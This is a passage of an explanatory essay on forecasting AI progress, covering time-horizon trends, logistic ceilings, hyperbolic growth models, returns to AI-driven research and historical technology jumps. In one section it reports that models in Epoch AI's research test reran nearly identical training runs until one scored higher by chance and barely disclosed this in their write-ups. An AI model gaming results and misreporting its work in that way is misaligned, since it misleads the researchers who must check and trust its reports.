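titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One had the forecast's shape, and the other was an alternative that also grows faster than an exponential. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. Waiting a year would not have helped much. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the forecast's constant doublings lead to a horizon of 95 minutes in March 2026 and its shortening doublings to 115 minutes. That gap is much smaller than the factor of two by which METR's choice of tasks can shift a horizon.

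Lifland revised the model in May 2025 to treat the size of the reduction as uncertain and to make shortening doublings more likely at longer horizons. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved this method's median date, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. In the May revision, the shape of the curve added 5 months and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13. A rebuilt model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than the April forecast had, mainly because it treats AI's contribution to research differently.

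### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Forecasters who expect a slowdown often draw a logistic curve. They need to know its ceiling, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where that ceiling is.

The solution of the logistic law shows why. Let E be the exponential curve that the logistic follows at the beginning. At any later time,

y = E(1 − y/K),

so the logistic is below its early exponential by exactly the fraction y/K. When y has reached 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 1 percent. At 10 percent of the ceiling the gap is still only 10 percent, and if doublings take four months, that puts the curve less than three weeks behind schedule. Even at half the ceiling, with one doubling left before growth stops altogether, the curve is only one doubling late.

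Suppose the exponential has reached 50 and the ceiling could be either 1,000 or 10,000. With the lower ceiling y would be 47.6, and with the higher one 49.8. Telling them apart requires measurements accurate to about 4 percent and an equally accurate estimate of the early growth rate. Few measures of AI are that precise. If errors can be as large as a factor of two, a ceiling may not become visible until y has passed half the ceiling.

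Lifland and Jurkovic ran into this problem in their other method, which began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks that has no fixed maximum score. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and they wanted to predict when it would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and fitted the rest of a logistic curve to past scores, which gave a date in 2026. When titotal fitted the ceiling as well, it came out barely above the latest score, which would mean progress was nearly over. titotal didn't believe this result either, and offered it as evidence that the ceiling couldn't be estimated from the data.

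Lifland and Jurkovic had tried other ceilings and found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But all the ceilings they tried were above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the score would never have reached 1.5. Their final simulation used each forecaster's own estimate instead of taking the fitted date directly, so the assumed ceiling had only a limited effect on it. In general, though, a logistic forecast made before the halfway point mostly reflects what the forecaster already believed about the ceiling.

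### Exponentials made of S-curves

A field does not necessarily slow down when one of its technologies nears its limits, because another may take over. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, follows a logistic curve, and levels off as the next one starts. If the first contributes 1 point, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, the totals after each of the first six methods are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. The total roughly doubles every two years, although each method stops growing.

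The total follows a nearly smooth exponential if each method starts well before the last has finished, but grows in visible bursts with pauses between them if the methods are far apart.

The sum is exponential only because each method contributes twice as much as the one before. If every method added 1 point, the total would be 1, 2, 3, 4, a straight line. If the contributions kept doubling and each gap between methods was also 10 percent shorter than the previous one, the total would follow a hyperbola. So a long exponential record is evidence that new methods have arrived soon enough and contributed enough to sustain the growth, but it does not explain why they should continue to do so.

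It is not clear how many technologies grow this way. In an online discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), one participant argued that most industries grow quickly, level off and often decline, and that technology as a whole consists of nested and overlapping S-curves. Another replied that productivity in semiconductors, farming, batteries and manufacturing had improved fairly continuously for decades or longer. Both accounts may fit the same data, because a steady fall in a product's price over forty years could be the combined effect of a dozen S-curves in the materials and machines used to make it.

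### World population and 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known hyperbolic forecast in *Science*. Biologists usually expected a growing population to slow down as its members competed for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, covering nearly two thousand years, and fitted the hyperbolic law to them. The result was

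N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. It corresponds to a b of about 1, so each doubling should take half as long as the one before. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, a Friday.

It matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent, and at first it also did well as a forecast. The actual figures in the table are United Nations estimates.

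| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than three decades, population was slightly ahead of the formula. Umpleby's 1987 article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to about 2000. The formula gave 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but only about 8.3 billion were alive on November 13 of that year.

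The growth law failed long before total population fell below its curve. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under the formula, the rate should have reached 2.1 percent in about 1980 and kept rising. Population had been ahead of the curve, so the falling rate took another thirty years or so to bring the total below it. The change was visible in the growth rate within a few years, but anyone tracking only total population would have learned of it a generation late.

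Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because food or space ran out. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the world average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation is that technological progress made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. For most of history, greater productivity had led to larger populations. That stopped in the twentieth century, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier population figures.

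Von Foerster and colleagues had given the date a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin covered only the scatter of the data around the curve and assumed that the law would continue to hold. The date was also less certain than the margin implied. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a hyperbola with a somewhat different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

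### One accelerating curve or separate eras

Interest in the hyperbola continued after the population forecast failed, because economic output kept growing after births fell. The argument over economic history also closely resembles the one over AI. It concerns whether output accelerated smoothly along a single hyperbola for thousands of years, or grew at a few different constant rates, with trend breaks when farming and industry began.

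Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a theory for the single curve. A population twice as large should produce about twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them because any number of people can use an idea at once. If technology also limits how many people the land can feed, better technology allows a larger population, which then improves technology further. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic law with b equal to 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that it held over most of history. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, and found that those with larger populations at the start later grew faster. This second test is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of one long curve.

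*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) instead proposes separate eras of growth. It models world output over two million years as the sum of four exponentials. A new era begins when a faster-growing term, negligible at first, overtakes the slower ones.

| Era | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
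| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

This four-exponential model had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The better fit is weaker evidence for separate eras than it seems, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so the exponentials were bound to follow the 54 data points more closely. Hanson also thought the 58-year term mainly smoothed the change from farming to industry, and preferred a version that combines three exponentials more flexibly to allow gradual transitions. If the next era sped up growth by as much as earlier ones had, output would double every week or two.

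Roodman tried to test the single curve more fairly by adding chance to it. In a simple hyperbolic fit, history follows a fixed path and the data scatter around it. In Roodman's model, random shocks occur at every moment and have lasting effects. For example, a plague that sets the economy back also slows the growth that follows. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gave a b of 0.55, so each doubling tends to take about a third less time than the one before. This is much faster acceleration than in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling takes 10 percent less time. In simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, output becomes infinite before 3000 BC in one case and is still finite in AD 5000 in others. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

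Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the fitted model it is practically certain. He does not take this literally, and concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could either surge or collapse.

Roodman also used the random model to test whether the industrial revolution was just a run of good luck on a single accelerating curve. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had been refitted to data that included the earlier surge. Since 1990, output has been persistently low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, high and low results should be mixed at random, so three very high results in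 a row suggest that the nineteenth century did break with the past. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes.

Garfinkel's objection concerns the data behind all these fits. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Estimates of ancient output are no more reliable, since researchers mostly derive them from the population figures. Asterisk's *GDP* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called one widely used set of pre-1820 output figures "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that it continued an older hyperbolic trend, and that a one-off transition fits at least as well.

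Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the single curve in the discussion, used a calculation that shows how much depends on a few uncertain population estimates. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the ten thousand years before AD 1 would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period. That is not far from what historians believe happened, so the evidence for an ancient acceleration nearly disappears. Christiano accepted that errors of this size were plausible.

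Garfinkel also estimated b from the population figures up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. The range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, so the figures are consistent with plain exponential growth before industrialisation. Roodman replied that what matters is whether b is above zero, since any positive value leads to infinity, and most of Garfinkel's range is positive. Even if the data are reliable, the estimate does not favour either side by much.

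Christiano thought the single curve should be favoured at first, because it needs fewer assumptions and because growth since 1500, where the data are better, sped up over several centuries rather than in one step. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two eras could easily take a few centuries, and that farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways, from energy and transport to education and organised research, that different growth rates would be unsurprising. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* considers accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past.

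Research on modern productivity gives some support to the idea of separate eras of growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially, as economists usually assume. The yearly gain rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for constant gains across countries and periods. On an ordinary axis, this growth is a straight line with a few trend breaks. So where the measurements are best, they don't look like a hyperbola. This doesn't refute Kremer or Roodman directly, because total output also depends on the number of workers and the amount of capital.

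Growth could still be explosive if it came in separate eras. Roodman points out that if each era in Hanson's sequence is much shorter and faster than the last, output still goes to infinity at a finite date. The two accounts differ more in what the early signs would be. On a hyperbola, growth in total output speeds up visibly for a long time before the steepest part. In a sequence of eras, total output can grow at a constant rate until shortly before the change, while some small part of the economy is already growing at the new rate. Hanson suggests science as an example, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Christiano described how this might happen with AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would hardly affect total growth while it was small. Once it made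 up a tenth of the economy, it would add at least 5 percentage points a year to total growth. After another year or two, it would add about 10.

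## Feedback from AI doing AI research

In Kremer's theory, population growth sped up because more people had more ideas. Forecasters who expect AI progress to speed up in a similar way usually argue that better AI systems can do more of the work of AI research, which should produce better systems sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economists who have since modeled this loop are less sure. In their models it can accelerate or die out, depending largely on one ratio.

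Many people call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham avoid the term in a July 2026 note for METR because writers use it differently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Whitfill and Cunningham ask whether an acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep improving faster and faster even if developers added no more researchers or computing power.

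### The threshold

Let A be the level of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort. Most models of the feedback start from a growth law that the economist Charles Jones proposed for technology in general in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−b)·R^a.

Here c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With a at 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 50 percent. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

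growth rate of A = c·R^a / A^b.

If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. When b is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent each time A doubles. AI companies have so far kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more computers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If better software makes AI cheaper to run as well as to train, each doubling of A lets those computers do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives

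growth rate of A = c·A^(a−b).

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, growth speeds up by about 7 percent per doubling (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.75, it slows by about 10 percent (2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90). Growth speeds up only if a/b is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and it equals 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second.

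Growth can accelerate slowly even after the ratio passes the threshold. At a ratio of 1.2, A follows the hyperbolic law with an exponent of only 0.1, and each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take 45 months instead of 60. A temporary burst is also possible at a ratio below 1. If AI took over research and tripled the effort within a few months, the growth rate would nearly double, because 3^0.6 is 1.9. In the fading case, the growth rate would then fall by 10 percent with each doubling, and software would have to improve about 80-fold before the rate returned to its starting level. Anyone measuring growth during that time could mistake the burst for a lasting change.

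The formula also assumes that an improvement feeds back into research immediately, but developers have to train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next. If each cycle takes six months, only ten fit into five years, and their total gain is finite even if each gain is larger than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that.

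### Estimates of the return to research

A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure a and b separately, but their ratio follows from past growth rates. While research effort and software both grow at steady rates, R^a has to grow exactly as fast as A^b. This gives

a/b = growth rate of A / growth rate of R.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows 2.5-fold each year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The paper compares this ratio with earlier estimates by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. It also compares it with the range that *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) derived from several fields of software.

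| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

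Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies wholly above it. The choice of inputs alone can move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. Tadepalli counts only staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind the July note, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also count computing power and assume that research inputs tripled each year. With inputs tripling, Tadepalli's figure for efficiency would give a ratio of 0.84. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which gives exactly 1, but they also cite a tenfold estimate, which would give 2.1.

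Even a reliable ratio would not show whether the loop sustains itself, because the threshold of 1 assumes that R rises in proportion to A. That may be true once AI does all the research, but today it does only part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly research effort currently responds to better AI. They assume that tripling A adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as tripling the computing power used in training does in Epoch AI's data. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

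Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of model capability raises research effort by about 9 percent at most. This figure comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Even at 9 percent per point, tripling A would raise research effort about 1.9-fold, well short of threefold.

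However, this is an average over more than a year in which AI went from barely helping researchers to helping them a lot. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the gain per point would have been about 17 percent, above the threshold. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that feedback was too weak over the whole period than that it is too weak now. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in July that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

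### Computing power for experiments

A laboratory that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have to run their experiments on the computers it already owned. Experiments take up most of a laboratory's research computing. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Suppose research effort depends on experiments as well as labour, so that R = N^s·E^(1−s), where N is the amount of research labour, E is the computing power available for experiments, and s is the weight of labour. If N rises with A but E stays fixed, R rises only as A^s, and growth accelerates only if s·a/b is above 1. If a/b is 1.2 and s is one half, growth slows by 13 percent per doubling of A instead of speeding up by 7 percent. This formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If it can't, research effort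 stops rising and growth slows by 29 percent per doubling, just as it would without feedback.

Better software could loosen this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much computing as before, the same machines can run twice as many. E then in effect grows with A, and the threshold returns to 1. But some experiments may be informative only near the size of the largest models. If a test always takes 1 percent of the computing used for the largest training run, better software does not reduce that amount, so a laboratory with fixed computing could never run more of these tests.

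Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power could replace each other fairly easily in one version of their model but hardly at all in the other. The objection that limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion therefore remains open, and it could be decisive. Tadepalli's estimates leave out experimental computing entirely.

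The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better AI helps pay for that growth. This is a second feedback loop, which could support an acceleration that software alone could not. But it should work more slowly because it needs new chips and data centres.

### Harder ideas and the slowest human step

Bloom and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

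The exponent b in the growth law already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. This rules out self-sustaining acceleration only if b is larger than a. It slows most industries because their products do little of the research. A better variety of wheat can't do the research needed to develop the next one, so someone has to hire more plant breeders. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers can grow along with the difficulty.

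A more serious concern is that b may not stay constant. Some improvements have a ceiling: a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. METR researchers tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1 percent of extra speed costing roughly $2,500. So there were still improvements to be found when the agents stalled.

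Partial automation sets another limit. Suppose AI does nine tenths of research at almost no cost, and every project also needs the remaining tenth. People can move all their effort to that tenth, which raises output tenfold, but no further. Tadepalli allows abundant work on some tasks to make up partly for a shortage on others. The most that research can then produce, with unlimited AI labour, is

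human-only output × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With σ at 0, the case in which every project needs every task, the limit at nine tenths is tenfold again. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it is about 370-fold. So the same degree of automation could leave people as a severe bottleneck or a mild one, and estimates of σ are poor.

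In either case the limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, so a self-sustaining acceleration needs two kinds of progress. AI has to do a growing share of the research, or human work will limit its speed. AI also has to need less computing power to run, because a fixed stock of computers will be spread over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1. The return for reducing the computing power needed is the 1.07 given above. The return for wider automation is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. It is high because METR's time horizon has grown quickly, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

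When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49 percent chance of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence and on a model that omits experimental computing. The model would also count AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue only as somewhat cheaper labour, so it leaves out an effect that could strengthen the feedback.

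Bottlenecks can also arise inside the software. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven abilities to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

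### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. It might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. If researchers discover the method while training runs are small but measure its benefit after runs have grown a thousandfold, they will credit the algorithm with a fourfold gain. Much of that gain came from the extra computing power, which would not be available if software were improving on a fixed stock of computers. Estimates of past growth in A and of the return to research would then be too high.

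Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without individual innovations. According to Tadepalli, their results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that don't depend on scale. If only that factor counted, efficiency would have grown by about 9 percent a year, and Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1.

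Davidson replies that companies probably measure their progress every few months or every year, so computing power has little time to grow between measurements. In another hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025. Its old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new algorithms and the 2025 amount of computing power, then work out how much the old algorithms would need to match it. In this example, they would need 2.5 times as much, so the true gain is 2.5-fold.

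Davidson considers a correction of this kind small, but the ratio depends on the logarithms of these gains. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers it by about a quarter, enough to take a return of 1.2 down to 0.9. This example uses invented numbers and is not an estimate, but it shows that a modest correction can change the answer when the published values are so close to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a different reply, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew larger models were coming. If computing power had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Scale also makes the shortage of experiments worse, because automated researchers with small budgets might test a valuable method, see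 almost no benefit and discard it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this difficulty.

### How much research AI could do by late 2026

In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method for the later stages of training. The published method they had to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

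GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 percent after Epoch AI accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they mentioned this barely or not at all in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data did better, as did Fable 5 when it had the full text, but none matched the original result. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out the research as well as coming up with the idea.

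This was a single, demanding task. Epoch AI compared each model's attempt with a published success, which many human projects with a similar budget would also have failed to match. But the AI company Prime Intellect found much the same when it tested research agents in August. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients similar to those already in the literature. The misleading write-ups also slow the feedback, because people have to check the results, which takes time.

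AI does better on the routine parts of research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. In a November post with the same title (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model.

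The model of partial automation gives a rough idea of how much such a rise could increase research output. If research consisted entirely of tasks like these, every project needed all of them, and failures took no time to find and repair, then raising the success rate from 23 to 46 percent would raise researchers' maximum output from 1.3 to 1.85 times what they could produce unaided. The real effect could be smaller, since people do have to find and repair the failures. The success rate is also hard to interpret, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

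These figures also cast doubt on Tadepalli's high return for wider automation, which assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. At OpenAI, the type of work mattered as well as its length. METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February, yet in October OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks. If AI with a longer horizon on METR's tasks automates less real research than Tadepalli assumes, people will remain a bottleneck for longer.

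Other figures suggest stronger feedback. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output. But OpenAI cautioned in its September post that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

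### What would confirm or refute the feedback

The most useful figure would be the yearly gain in software efficiency, measured at a fixed amount of computing power, as Davidson proposes. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could measure this rate by retraining small models with new methods, but outsiders don't have the data.

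Gains in software efficiency have to be compared with the research effort that went into them. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grows much faster than before and software efficiency does not, the return to research is falling. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, so nobody outside the laboratories can do this calculation properly.

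Direct experiments could fill some of the gaps. A laboratory could randomly assign older and newer models to similar teams and measure how much more research the teams with the newer model complete. If the other estimates hold, a gain well above 15 percent per ECI point, repeated over several generations of models, would be strong evidence that feedback had passed the threshold. Giving teams different amounts of computing power and AI labour would show whether one can replace the other. Epoch AI also plans to repeat its test of invention. If a model matched a human method it had never seen, that would weaken the case that people remain essential for new ideas.

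The shape of the trend is weaker evidence. Gradually strengthening feedback should produce smooth acceleration, but so can larger budgets, and a single new technique can cause a jump without any feedback. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, attributed most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress to AI doing research. Even if METR is right, the loop may not be able to sustain itself. The clearest test would be a slowdown in the growth of staff and computing power. Progress would slow too if it depended on those inputs, but it would keep accelerating if feedback were above the threshold for sustaining itself.

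## How often technologies have jumped, and why

Technologies jumped long before machines could do research, so feedback is not the only possible cause of sudden growth. Some forecasters have searched the history of technology to find out how often jumps happen. Grace's examples, including the *Great Eastern* and the first intercontinental missile, come from the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The group added to the investigation until 2020.

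### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts (2019), many suggestions came from Facebook, Quora and people responding to a bounty, and the researchers found others by searching for images of abrupt graphs. For each technology they studied, they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and collected past records. They then judged whether the trend looked like a straight line or an exponential, and when it had begun. They calculated the earlier rate of progress as the average rate between the first and last records of that trend.

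When the trend is a straight line, the size of a jump in years is

(new record − old record) / earlier yearly gain − years since the old record.

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records. Because of the last term, a century's worth of progress made all at once does not count as a jump if it follows a century without any.

One of the largest jumps in the data came from a balloon flight. A balloon reached 2,700 metres in December 1783, and another reached 4,000 metres in 1784. AI Impacts started the trend at 200 metres in 200 BC, so by the 1783 flight the altitude record had risen by 2,500 metres in 1,984 years, or about 1.26 metres a year. At that rate the next 1,300 metres would have taken 1,032 years, but they took a few months at most.

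The early heights are little more than guesses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) estimates that an exploding gunpowder store threw debris about 2.5 kilometres into the air in 1280, and does not rule out that ancient kites reached one or two kilometres. The balloon flight was a thousand years ahead of the trend over all previous history, and would still have been more than a century ahead if the earlier rate had been ten times higher. But the jump nearly disappears if the trend starts with balloons, which had gone from 24 metres to 2,700 in three and a half months. At that pace, another 1,300 metres would have taken less than two months.

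The choice of measure matters as much. When AI Impacts (2022) counted only heights reached by people, including mountaineers, the early balloon flights no longer registered as jumps. The only jump since 1800 of more than ten years' progress was then Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight, a jump of 23 years.

"Large" jumps, those equal to a century or more of progress, are easy to find in sparse or erratic data, where nobody could have confidently predicted the next value. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. The jump made by the 1784 balloon, for example, was large but not robust.

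The full tally covers 38 trends, although Grace's summary opens with a figure of 37. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. There were 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can break records in several related trends. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set a speed record for passengers and another for military payloads.

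| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of any object | 227 |
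| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Why the share is not a base rate

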